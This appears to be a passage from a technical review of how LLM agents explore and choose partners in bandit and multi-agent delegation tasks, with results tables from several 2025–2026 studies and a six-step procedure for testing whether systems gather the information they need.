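Ignorance of exploration rules does not explain these results. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, calculate every option's score and then act on the scores. It identified the highest-scoring option correctly 87% of the time. Even then, it chose that option in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it took the best of the options it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this second figure at 64%.)

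The models did much better when they did not have to decide whether to explore. The most effective remedy that Schmied and colleagues compared was to try every option once before the model took over. The largest model's regret then came close to that of UCB. It could use information about the options reasonably well but did not collect enough of it on its own. The remedy requires one trial per option, which is manageable with ten options but slow with hundreds. A strong partner can also fail its only trial, the kind of bad luck described earlier.

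### Training on bandit problems

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat behavior that earned rewards, can increase exploration. After this training on bandit problems, the share of options that the smallest Gemma 2 model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. Adding a reward during training for choosing an untried option raised that share further, from about 50% to 70%.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in four ways. One version learned from worked examples of UCB calculations. The others used reinforcement learning and earned a reward for the bandit's own payoffs, for low regret or for agreeing with UCB's choice. The 7-billion-parameter models then played 64 test problems:

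| Decision maker | Average reward, 300 rounds | Share of choices that were the best option | Suffix failures from round 50 | Suffix failures from round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no bandit training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, rewarded with payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen, rewarded for low regret | 1.01 | 81.1% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Qwen, trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
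| Qwen, rewarded for agreeing with UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3.1% | 4.7% |

Training improved the average reward in every case but also introduced suffix failures. The untrained model had none because it chose the option with the best record in only 65% of the 300 rounds, so it kept returning to every option, including the best one. The evidence that trained models fail more often than UCB is weaker. Out of 64 runs, the highest number of failures in the table is six, compared with three for UCB, and the model rewarded with payoffs did no worse than UCB.

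The reasoning of the model rewarded for agreeing with UCB is better evidence that training can teach a flawed rule. In 98% of its explanations, the model scored option *a* as

(average reward of *a*) + *C* × √(log(*n_a* + 1) / *n_a*),

where *n_a* is the number of times it had tried *a*. In the real UCB rule, the logarithm is of the total number of rounds, so the bonus for a neglected option keeps growing. In the model's version the bonus stays the same until the model tries that option again.

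Suppose one partner has failed its only task and another has a steady success rate of 60%. With *C* at 0.5, the value the UCB teacher used, the model's formula gives the first partner a score of 0.42. That score never changes, so the first partner gets no more work. Real UCB would give it a second task within the first 20 tasks.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model uses this version because UCB itself soon becomes mostly greedy. In the first 50 rounds, UCB chose the option with the best record 83% of the time, so a student model could earn most of the reward for agreeing with it without learning when to explore. The model often miscalculated even its own formula, and when it departed from the formula, it usually chose the option with the best record.

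The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve when the reward was for low regret, although it did learn from UCB as a teacher.

### Choosing between two peers

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the bandit problem into a delegation task. A language model hands 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to peer A or peer B. Before each choice, it sees how many questions each peer has attempted and how many it got right. The prompt also includes a warning that a peer with few attempts may deserve more testing. Peer A is right 60% of the time and peer B 50%.

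Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did the task 30 times. All three tended to give almost all the questions to one peer, often the weaker one. UCB gave most of the questions to peer A but still tried peer B.

In this version of the test, the better peer is hard to identify, and choosing the wrong one does little harm. Even if each peer answered 25 questions, the better one would have the worse record about 20% of the time. A model that gives all 50 questions to the weaker peer loses only 5 correct answers. In another version, peer A was right only 10% of the time and peer B still 50%. Even then, Qwen often gave nearly all the questions to peer A, for an expected loss of about 20 correct answers. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models across these versions, but it also often settled almost entirely on one peer.

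Choi and colleagues then tested whether Qwen could do better with help when choosing between peers with success rates of 60% and 40%. They counted a run as locked in if Qwen chose the weaker peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| How the system chose a peer | Runs locked in to the weaker peer |
|---|---|
| Qwen with the usual prompt | 50.0% |
| Qwen with the UCB formula in the prompt | 23.3% |
| Qwen with UCB scores from a calculator | 0% |
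| UCB without a language model | 0% |

Choosing a peer by coin toss and never switching would also lock in to the weaker peer half the time. The calculator solved the problem, but the language model added nothing to the decision, since its regret was almost the same as UCB's (9.9 against 9.8). For a choice this simple, a developer can let a few lines of code pick the peer and use the language model only for the task.

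Qwen followed scores a calculator gave it, while Gemma 2 often did not act on scores it had worked out correctly. The experiments used different models, prompts and numbers of options, so they do not show whether the source of the scores caused this difference.

### When every agent chooses whom to consult

In a larger system, several agents may test each other at once while their answers change. Choi and colleagues model this as a *partially observable stochastic game*, a POMDP with more than one decision maker. The hidden state includes every agent's abilities and all the information relevant to the task. In each round, every agent picks a peer to consult, reads that peer's answer and revises its own. Before choosing a peer, an agent sees its own record with each peer and a numerical summary of everyone's latest answers, but not the answers themselves.

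Let *μ*(*a*, *t*) be the reward an agent can expect from consulting peer *a* in round *t*, and let *a_t* be the peer it picks. Its regret over *T* rounds is

Σ [max *μ*(*a*, *t*) − *μ*(*a_t*, *t*)],

where the sum runs over the rounds and the maximum over all peers. The best peer can differ from round to round, because a peer that has just consulted a strong agent may now have a better answer to pass on. Solving the whole game exactly would take far too much computation, so the paper proposes a simpler method called *MACE* (Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration), in which each agent treats its choice of peer as a separate bandit problem.

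MACE describes each possible consultation with a list *x* of nine numbers. Six of them measure how much the peer's latest answer differs from the agent's own and from everyone else's. The others are the peer's past success, the round number and a constant. The agent then consults the peer with the highest value of

*θ_a* · *x* + *α* × √(*x*ᵀ *A_a*⁻¹ *x*).

The first term predicts the reward, using weights *θ_a* that the agent learns separately for each peer *a*. The second term is an exploration bonus. The matrix *A_a* records the circumstances in which the agent has consulted peer *a* before, and the bonus is large when the current circumstances differ from those. The agent may therefore test a familiar peer again when a new kind of disagreement arises.

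The agent's reward after each consultation is the average of its new score and its improvement over the old one. If answers are either right or wrong, the reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.5 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and -0.5 for abandoning a right answer. Training therefore requires the correct answer after every round. Benchmarks supply correct answers, but in ordinary use someone would have to check the agent's answers.

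### What MACE gained

Choi and colleagues compared MACE with three other ways of picking a peer. The first gave the language model the same numbers that MACE receives and prompted it to balance exploration and exploitation. The second chose a peer at random, and the third had each agent always consult its neighbor.

The first test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two documents. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received one of ten passages, only two of which were relevant, and consulted each other for five rounds. The math and science tests used GPT-5 and three much weaker models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These agents consulted each other for three rounds per question. MACE learned on the first half of the questions and ran without further updates on the second half. The table gives the agents' average accuracy after the last round.

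| Test | MACE | Prompted model | Random peer | Fixed neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, first half | 31.3% | 22.6% | 27.3% | 27.0% |
| HotpotQA, second half | 26.9% | 24.3% | 23.8% | 24.7% |
| Math500, first half | 64.5% | 61.8% | 56.1% | 59.9% |
| Math500, second half | 68.3% | 60.3% | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), first half | 54.0% | 43.4% | 47.5% | 46.0% |
| GPQA, second half | 57.6% | 46.0% | 43.9% | 45.2% |

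MACE did best throughout. The prompted models did worse than random choice in the first half of HotpotQA and GPQA, but better in the second half of both and in both halves of Math500. Describing the peers in words instead of numbers made almost no difference.

The exploration bonus accounts for much of MACE's advantage. Without it, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 31.3% to 21.0% in the first half and from 26.9% to 19.3% in the second, which was worse than random choice in both halves. A very large bonus also did worse than a moderate one, because the agents kept testing peers they already knew enough about.

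In HotpotQA, different agents held the relevant passages for each question, so the task doesn't really test learning what a partner can do. No peer is better than the others in the long run, though staying with one is clearly a mistake. MACE can instead learn what a useful answer looks like, for example that it differs from the agent's own. This knowledge carried over to a second set of multi-document questions, where MACE reached 18.2% without further learning, compared with 16.2% for random choice and 12.3% for prompted models.

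The math and science tests are closer to the problem of partners with unknown abilities, and the weak models had the most to gain on them. On the first half of GPQA, MACE raised Qwen from 35% to 58% and Llama from 28% to 49%. Neither improved with prompting alone. Mistral rose from 10% to 42% with MACE and did slightly better with prompting, reaching 47%.

Choi and colleagues also report that GPT-5, when prompted, consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 rounds on GPQA. This narrow choice of partner did little harm. GPT-5 was already the strongest model in the group, and its accuracy rose from 64% to 66% over the three rounds.

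Before consulting other agents, GPT-5 answered about 60% of the GPQA questions and about 86% of the math questions correctly. Both figures are above the MACE averages in the table for the same halves. A system that needs only one answer per question, rather than a good answer from every agent, would do better to find out that GPT-5 is the strongest agent and use it.

### Similar partners and newer models

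Exploration helps less when partners are about equally good. Choi and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. MACE and prompting had similar regret. MACE's average accuracy was still higher, by 2 points in the first half and 4 in the second, but each half had only 99 questions. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on Math500, MACE was about 1 point ahead of the next-best method in both halves.

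Their theory predicts this pattern. They prove that, in a problem they constructed for the proof, greedy choice loses at least *δ*/8 per round after the first, where *δ* measures how widely the peers' abilities vary. For two peers whose success rates differ by Δ, *δ* is Δ/2, so the loss is at least Δ/16 per round. For MACE, they prove that regret grows at most like √*T* × log *T*. This proof assumes that rewards follow a fixed linear formula, which may not hold for real agents that learn from each other.

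Newer models have replaced all the ones in these experiments. The more recent test of Claude Opus 5.5 had it search for a hidden peg with a camera and did not involve choosing partners. These studies therefore don't show whether the frontier models of late 2026 still settle on a partner too early.

### Consulting the wrong partner, and wasting the right one

An agent can also lose accuracy by consulting others. In the fixed arrangement on Math500, Llama always consulted Mistral, which answered only 3% of the problems correctly at the start. After one round, Llama's accuracy fell from 32% to 18%. It recovered later, as Mistral's answers improved.

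Mistral improved because it read the answers of its fixed neighbor, GPT-5, which was right about 87% of the time. Yet Mistral's accuracy was only 41% after the first round and 64% after the third. Better exploration could not have closed the gap between Mistral and GPT-5, because Mistral already had the best partner available. Choi and colleagues do not report whether Mistral misinterpreted GPT-5's answers, gave them too little weight or copied them incorrectly.

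Failing to discover who is able is therefore a separate problem from failing to use that ability, and *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tries to measure each. Teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. If a team does better when told who the expert is, it had trouble finding the expert. If it still does worse than the expert alone after being told, it had trouble using the expert's knowledge.

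Three of the tasks come from psychology. In two survival exercises, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates in a student election, and the information everyone shares points to the wrong candidate. The researchers gave the extra information the team needed to one member or divided it among several. The teams consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or both. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than the expert's.

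| Task | One expert, not named | One expert, named | Several experts, not named | Several experts, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 79% | 82% | 113% | 110% |
| Yacht survival | 56% | 59% | 50% | 42% |
| Student election | 99% | 74% | 66% | 17% |

In the survival exercises, naming the expert made no clear difference, so the teams mainly struggled to use the expert's knowledge. In the election with several experts, naming them removed most of the extra error. This estimate is rough because each of the two figures has a standard error of about 17 points.

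### Why teams did not defer to the expert

The transcripts suggest that teams did worse than their experts because they compromised with them instead of deferring to them. In the moon exercise, one expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another member proposed eighth place as a compromise. In the moon and election exercises, teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to the expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), while teams that deferred more had smaller ones. The yacht exercise showed the same tendency, but not clearly enough to rule out chance.

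These are only correlations. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not compare such models with versions that lacked the training.

Larger teams also fell further behind the expert, as each additional member diluted the expert's contribution. This averaging of opinions also made teams hard to sabotage. When one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to promote it, the team's result hardly suffered. A team that always deferred to one member would lose that protection if it picked the wrong one.

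If the expert agent is known and trusted, the simplest remedy is to use its answer without discussion. For now, the researchers recommend assigning explicit roles and workflows, but someone still has to find out which agent should get which role.

### How large the gap is on harder questions

The same study is best known for finding that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short on standard AI benchmarks. Its abstract and conclusion describe this as the shortfall when teams knew who the expert was, but the detailed results show that the figures come from teams that did not know. The figures are also relative to an ideal that is much stronger than the team's best member, since it counts a question as correct if at least one member answered it correctly.

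Each benchmark had its own team of four, drawn from models that ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each test used 100 questions:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
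| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 28%, which is 41.1% below the ideal of 47.5% but only 1 point below the best single model. The team fell far short of the best single model only on MATH-500, where it scored 10.5 points lower. When teams knew who the expert was, they beat the best single model on every benchmark except MMLU Pro.

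The ideal also overstates what a team could achieve, because lucky guesses count as expertise. If four models guessed at random on a question with four possible answers, at least one would be right 68% of the time, but no team could tell from the discussion which guess to trust.

Finding the expert seems to have been a larger part of the problem on these benchmarks than in the survival exercises. Naming the expert closed about 80% of the gap to the ideal on SimpleQA, 75% on MATH-500, 55% on GPQA and 41% on Humanity's Last Exam. It made no difference on MMLU Pro.

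But the expert in these tests was whichever model did best on that particular question, so naming it came close to revealing the right answer. A real team that tested its members beforehand might, at best, learn which model tends to be right on which kind of question.

### Declared capabilities

In some systems, agents publish what they can do so that others don't have to test them. In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, each agent has an *agent card*, a machine-readable file that lists the agent's name and address and describes its skills. A coordinator can read the cards and rule out agents that do not offer the right kind of service.

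An agent's card contains its operator's claims about what it can do, not measurements of its performance. A coordinator that reads "reviews legal contracts" cannot tell how often the reviews are correct, or on which contracts. The agent's performance may also change when the operator replaces the underlying model, even if the card stays the same. Asking the model how confident it is may not help much either. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work that found stated confidence to be a poor guide to choosing partners.

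A card is less informative the more often weak agents claim the skill, as with partner B's answer about its own strength. A coordinator can still use the claim as a starting estimate and correct it as results come in. Suppose an agent's operator claims a success rate of 90%, and the coordinator gives this claim the same weight as nine successes in ten observed tasks. If the agent then succeeds at 12 of its first 30 tasks, the new estimate is (9 + 12)/(10 + 30), or 52.5%, and the coordinator gives the work to partner A, whose rate is 60%. If the coordinator had given the claim the weight of 100 tasks, the estimate would still be 78% and the agent would keep the work. The right weight depends on how accurate similar claims have been.

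Like other underestimates, a card that leaves out a real skill is harder to correct than one that exaggerates the agent's skills. Under an all-or-nothing matching rule like PANDA's, the agent gets no tasks that need the missing skill, so it has no chance to show it.

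## How to test whether a system gathers the information it needs

A system that never tries an able partner produces no error message. The coordinator who gave all 100 tasks to partner A expected 60 successes and got them. To detect this failure, testers have to know facts that the system doesn't, so they usually need a simulator or partners whose success rates they control. The procedure has six steps, and the same test runs can often be used for several of them.

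| Step | What to change | What to measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply the hidden facts, then withhold them | The ranking of the candidate systems | The ranking reverses |
| 2 | Compare the system with a good adaptive policy as well as with full information | How much of the loss was avoidable | The avoidable loss per task stays the same in longer jobs |
| 3 | Plant hard cases | Whether the system ever takes the informative action | It never does |
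| 4 | Vary the number of tasks, the cost of a probe and the share of facts hidden | How often the system probes | The probing rate does not respond |
| 5 | Tell the system the answer | How much of the loss remains | Most of it remains, so the system has trouble using what it knows |
| 6 | Change a partner's ability midway | How long the system takes to reassign the work | It never does |

### Step 1: supply the hidden facts, then withhold them

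Many facts about a partner make no difference to what the system should do, so a test doesn't need to hide them. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, call two possible partner behaviors *strategically equivalent* if exactly the same responses are best against both. For example, if partner B succeeds at either 20% or 40% of tasks and A does better than both, A should get the work either way, and a system that never learns B's rate loses nothing. If B's rate is either 20% or 90%, and A's is in between, the system needs to know which it is to assign the work correctly. In a small problem, the tester can list the partner's possible behaviors, work out the best responses to each and group the behaviors that share them. The test should hide which group the partner belongs to. Differences within a group make a good control, since a system that spends effort learning about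 them is probing without a reason.

The tester then runs every candidate system twice, once with the facts supplied and once with them withheld. In the A-and-B example, the plug-in rule beats the one-probe rule when the coordinator knows B's type but loses to it when the coordinator does not. Joint moves by pairs of robots lost their advantage on sparse networks in the same way.

A ranking of methods means little if some were tuned more than others. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, tried up to 140 settings for each method on each task and found that the settings made a large difference. It chose among them using partners that appeared in neither the training nor the final test. When the methods were tuned equally, some older ones did surprisingly well against newer ones designed to improve on them.

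Withholding information can also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to discovery. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, controlled for this when they had 32 language models solve small mazes. Each model first worked alone with the whole map. It then worked alone with two incomplete maps, each hiding about half the squares, that together showed the whole maze. Finally, it worked with a second copy of itself, and each had one of the incomplete maps. About a third of the models did significantly worse with the split map even when working alone. Nearly all did worse with a partner than alone, and having to combine two maps cannot explain this further drop.

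A misunderstanding can survive when the early evidence fits both readings, as happened with one failed pair. One agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same under either reading, so the agents did not notice the problem at once. Like an uninformative price for a seller, these squares could not help them tell the two readings apart.

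### Step 2: split the loss

Since every learner has to pay something to learn, the tester should separate that cost from the loss that the system could have avoided. Let *F* be the expected total when every fact is known, *R* the total for a good adaptive policy that starts with the same information as the system, and *S* the system's own total. Then

*F* − *S* = (*F* − *R*) + (*R* − *S*).

*F* − *R* is the cost of learning, and *R* − *S* is the avoidable loss. For the plug-in rule in the A-and-B example, *F* is 72 and *S* is 60, so the rule loses 12 successes per 100 tasks. How these divide depends on the reference policy:

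| Reference policy | Expected successes | Cost of learning | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give B one task, then commit | 65.82 | 6.18 | 5.82 |
| Give B two tasks, then commit | 68.3 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| Use B until the probability that it is strong falls below 2%, then use A | 71.1 | 0.9 | 11.1 |

The last policy gives a weak B only about three tasks on average and abandons a strong B in fewer than 2% of cases. No policy can do much better, so over 90% of the plug-in rule's loss was avoidable. A tester who used the one-probe rule as the reference would have estimated that just under half was avoidable. A reference that falls short of the best possible policy always understates the avoidable loss, because it makes the loss required for learning look larger than it is. The figure of 5.82 is therefore a lower bound on the avoidable loss, and a tester should try several references and keep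 the best.

The same error can affect real benchmarks. *JaxAHT* divides each team's score by the score of a *best response*, the policy that does best with a given partner. It estimated most of these scores by training an agent with that partner alone. Some agents trained with many partners then scored higher than the estimates, probably because some partners are hard to learn with and experience with others helps. *JaxAHT* therefore raised its estimates to the highest scores observed.

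A best response is also tailored to its partner in advance, so its score estimates *F*, not *R*. The same is true of an older procedure that *RecBayes* (2025) uses and credits to Stone and colleagues. The tester measures an established team's performance, replaces a random member with the agent under test, and measures again. The original members already know how to work together, so the difference between the two results includes what is unavoidably lost during learning as well as any avoidable loss.

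A useful minimum test is whether a system does better than random choice. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that train a model to adapt by reading the history of its own interactions. In a cooking game with unfamiliar partners, both often did worse than random play, and their scores hardly improved over many episodes. One method, Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict an expert's best action, so it does not learn to explore.

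A tester can check whether a loss is temporary by repeating the run with more tasks. If the system learns, its avoidable loss per task should fall toward zero as the number of tasks grows. The plug-in rule's loss does not fall: it is about 0.11 successes per task over 100 tasks and about 0.12 over 1,000.

### Step 3: plant hard cases

Ordinary test cases can miss the flaw, as the standard tiger problem does with QMDP. Four kinds of planted case are useful.

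The simplest test has a capable partner fail first. With the earlier 90% and 60% partners, a tester can script a failure for the stronger one and a success for the weaker one, then leave later results to chance. A run is stuck if the system gives the stronger partner no more work. The share of stuck runs, multiplied by the 0.06 probability of such a start, estimates how much this bad luck adds to the failure rate in normal use.

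A decoy takes more preparation. The tester picks an inferior action and writes a false account of the problem that gives this action its true reward but makes it the best choice. The system then starts with data that fit the false account. For the seller whose true demand is 20 − 2*p*, these data could be several days of sales at a price of 8 and a market report that puts demand at 8 − 0.5*p*. The tester should record the system's forecasts as well as its revenue. If the forecasts are accurate but revenue stays below what the best price would earn, the decoy has worked.

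Another case offers an action that provides information but earns nothing, such as the earlier test that identifies the one capable partner among 100. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a related case called Deep Sea. An agent crosses a grid in *N* steps, moving left or right at each one. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/*N*, and moves left carry none. An agent that always moves right receives a reward of 1 at the end, for a net gain of 0.99, but a single move left forfeits that reward. Random moves earn it once in 2^*N* attempts on average, or about once in a million when *N* is 20. Of the three learning algorithms the paper compared, only the one designed for exploration coped with large grids.

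The last case adds a free waiting action that reveals nothing, like the one that exposed QMDP's flaw in the tiger problem.

Each of these cases needs a counterpart in which probing is a waste, for example because every partner is equally good. Otherwise, a system that probes constantly will pass every test.

### Step 4: vary the horizon, the cost of a probe and the share of facts hidden

A system that probes for good reasons should probe more when it has more time to use what it learns. In the A-and-B example, giving B the first of two tasks loses 0.06 successes on average compared with always using A. The same one-probe rule gains 0.42 successes over ten tasks and 5.82 over 100. If setting up a new partner also loses some successes, the rule is still worth using over 100 tasks as long as that loss is below 5.82. A tester can therefore calculate roughly where probing should start and stop,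 then plot how often the system probes B for jobs of different lengths. A flat line at zero indicates a greedy system, while a flat line above zero indicates a fixed habit of probing, which may work well in long jobs but waste effort in short ones. Some good rules also fail this test on short jobs. Information-directed sampling, for example, ignores the deadline and would probe B even on the last task.

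The tester can vary the share of hidden facts by supplying some of the partners' success rates and withholding the rest. With five partners and four kinds of task there are twenty rates, so the test might hide none, five, ten and then all of them. The loss should rise gradually. If it jumps when even one rate is missing, the system probably relies on a rule that fails when any information is missing.

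A test of memory shows why one setting isn't enough. Osband and colleagues measured how long agents could remember one piece of information. One agent did well for up to 30 steps but no better than random beyond that, because its training had covered only 30 steps at a time. Testing only at 20 steps would have missed this limit, and testing only at 40 would have suggested that the agent had no memory.

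A test should also measure how the system behaves, because the final result can stay the same when behavior changes. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) put language-model agents through four experiments from research on human teamwork and varied how much the agents could say, how much they could see and, in two experiments, how many took part. In one experiment, agents trade shapes to fill orders. Removing a display of teammates' progress barely changed GPT-5.5's earnings, which stayed between 331 and 335 in every version, but the share of trade offers that agents accepted rose from 14–18% to 55–86%.

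### Step 5: tell the system the answer

Next, the tester tells the system plainly which partner is best for the task. Suppose the system averages 60 successes when it has to find out about B and 66 when it is told whom to use, while perfect use of the same information would yield 72. Half of the 12-success shortfall then comes from failing to discover who is better, and half from failing to act on that knowledge. In the survival exercises, the teams of language models that did little better after learning who their expert was had the second problem, which more exploration would not fix.

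How a system receives information about its partners can affect whether it uses that information. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven language models long tasks and let them delegate parts of the work to each other. In some versions, a model could look up a card with each peer's past success rates for different skills. Delegations went to the peer with the best record for the skill involved 14.2% of the time without the cards and 29.5% of the time when models could look them up. When the prompt also contained the information from the start, the figure was only 20.8%. A tester should therefore try presenting the information in more than one way before concluding that a system cannot use it.

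Better choices of peer did not measurably improve the final results. Gao and colleagues rightly take this as a reason to measure delegation decisions separately. A possible explanation from their counts is that the models delegated much less often when they could request the cards, so fewer delegations went to the best peer even though a larger share did. Without the cards, 14.2% of 339 scored delegations (about 48) went to the best peer. With the cards available on request, 29.5% of 122 did (about 36).

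They also estimate that ideal delegation would raise success rates by 15 to 31 percentage points. This assumes that the best peer for the main skill does the whole task and succeeds as often as its record suggests. Much of the improvement would come from replacing a weak model with a strong one. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, would go from 17% to 80% on one set of tasks. The estimate also leaves out the effort of learning the peers' records, so it describes a system with full information.

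A tester can also separate discovery from use by asking the system what it believes. After every action, *CollabSim* queries each agent about the state of the task, its teammates' intentions and its own reasoning. If an agent names the right partner but gives the work to another, it has made the discovery but failed to use it. The tester should keep these questions out of the agent's later prompts, since they might remind it to think about its partners. The framework also measures how similar the agents' answers are, but similar answers can all be wrong.

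### Step 6: change a partner's ability midway

The most revealing change to test is an improvement in a partner the system has stopped using, because only a system that still tries that partner occasionally will detect it.

Suppose A succeeds at 60% of tasks throughout, while B succeeds at 20% of the first 50 tasks and 90% of the next 50. A system that gives B every tenth task loses about two successes in the first half. It will try B within ten tasks of the improvement, but it may be slow to act on the result. If B succeeded once in its first five tries, it needs about seven more tries at its new rate before its overall average passes 60%. Those tries would take 70 tasks, and only 50 remain. To pass this test, a system has to keep checking B and give less weight to old results.

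The tester should record how many tasks pass before B gets most of the work. Runs in which nothing changes show how much the constant checking reduces performance. The system must also keep learning during the test. For the second half of their experiments, Choi and colleagues froze what MACE had learned, which shows whether the learning was useful but prevents MACE from responding to a new situation.

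Davidson and colleagues swapped one of the two agents in a maze partway through their conversation. One opening message from o3, a strong model, greatly improved the results of two weaker models, even though o3 could see only half the map. The longer two weak models had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3. These results show that early exchanges have lasting effects, so a tester should swap agents at several points in the conversation. The experiment did not measure whether the remaining agent noticed that its partner had changed.

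### Why averages mislead

With the 90% and 60% partners, the few runs with the unlucky start raise the greedy algorithm's average loss over 1,000 tasks by 18 successes. Another system might lose 18 in every run because it tests its partners thoroughly. Only the greedy algorithm would need repair, even though the two systems would have the same average loss.

The two-peer test by Choi and colleagues shows the same problem in real data. They plotted how many of the 50 questions went to peer A in each of 30 runs, and the language models' results formed two peaks, one near 0 and one near 50. If peer A received 48 questions in half the runs and 2 in the other half, the average would be 25, the same as for a system that divided the questions evenly in every run. A report should therefore show the result of every run, or at least the share of runs with suffix failures.

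Rare failures also require many runs. If a failure occurs in a fraction *q* of runs, the probability of seeing at least one in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Share of runs that fail | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers of runs are only enough to see a failure. A tester needs about 435 runs of each system to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%.

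A run here means one complete opportunity for the system to get stuck, so a system that keeps its memory through 100 tasks has completed one run, not 100. An agent whose exploration depends on its training has to be retrained for each run. *JaxAHT* used five training runs per method in its main comparison. If a failure affects 20% of runs, five runs have about a one-in-three chance of missing it. More runs would often be feasible, since the JaxAHT library can train one method 300 times on a small foraging task in about two hours on a single graphics processor.

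Scripting the bad luck, as in step 3, requires fewer runs because the rare situation occurs every time. It works only for the kinds of bad luck the tester has thought of.

### What existing test suites cover

The table shows which of the six steps match what each study varies in its main experiments. *Partly* means the study includes something similar but does not run the full step.

| Test | 1: supply and withhold | 2: split the loss | 3: hard cases | 4: vary conditions | 5: tell the answer | 6: change midway |
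|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues (bsuite) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Davidson and colleagues (mazes) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| *JaxAHT* | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Jing and colleagues (ICRL4AHT) | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Sriraman and colleagues (ConventionPlay) | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Gao and colleagues (DecisionBench) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
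| *CollabSim* | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Choi and colleagues (two peers) | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |

Osband and colleagues' bsuite is now mainly of historical interest, but it isolates exploration better than newer suites do. It makes a problem steadily harder and scores Deep Sea, one of its exploration problems, by the share of runs that succeed, so a few good runs can't produce a high score when most runs fail. However, its tasks don't include partners.

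The newer suites include partners but usually test several abilities at once. In the maze study, an agent can ask its partner for the missing half of the map, so the study mostly tests communication. One *CollabSim* experiment resembles a decoy because the information all members share points to the wrong candidate, but a decoy misleads through the rewards of repeated choices, and these agents vote only at the start and end. Sriraman and colleagues come closest to a hard case for probing, since some of their test partners can follow only certain conventions and the agent has to find out which. Jing and colleagues keep every partner's behavior fixed so that any adaptation must come from the agent under test, and this rules out step 6.

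The two-peer test would be the easiest to extend. It already has a good reference policy, and a few lines of code could script an early failure, add a test or a free wait, or change a peer's success rate after 25 questions. At 50 questions per run, 59 runs require 2,950 delegation decisions per condition.

### What these tests cannot show

Good results with one set of partners do not guarantee good results with others. In *JaxAHT*, no method was best on every task. Methods that explicitly model the partner helped in a kitchen game, where the two cooks take different roles, but made little difference in a foraging game and hurt performance in a small version of the card game Hanabi. Gao and colleagues found that the more a model gained from information about peers on one set of tasks, the less it tended to gain on another, with a correlation of −0.38. This is weak evidence because it covers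 only eleven models, but it gives no reason to expect the results to carry over.

Even a large set of test partners is inadequate if they are all alike. *JaxAHT* checks for this by pairing each partner with the best response to every other partner. If these pairs score about as well as partners paired with their own best responses, the partners do not require different behavior. This check can show that two partners in the suite are too similar, but not that the suite lacks a kind of partner.

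The setup around the system also affects test results. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), a benchmark for joint decisions by agents that each see only part of the situation, used one fixed arrangement of prompts and tools. It did not extensively vary the mix of partners or the time allowed for discussion, and it presents its results as representative of that arrangement only.

A larger suite of test partners cannot remove the problem entirely. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that every learning algorithm fails with some adaptive partner, even among partners who always give it another chance. A tester can still hold out a whole kind of partner from training, instead of a few individuals of each kind. Jing and colleagues trained with partners that had learned the game and tested with partners that followed hand-written rules. Passing such a test provides evidence about one more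 kind of partner, but any kind that nobody thought to include remains untested.
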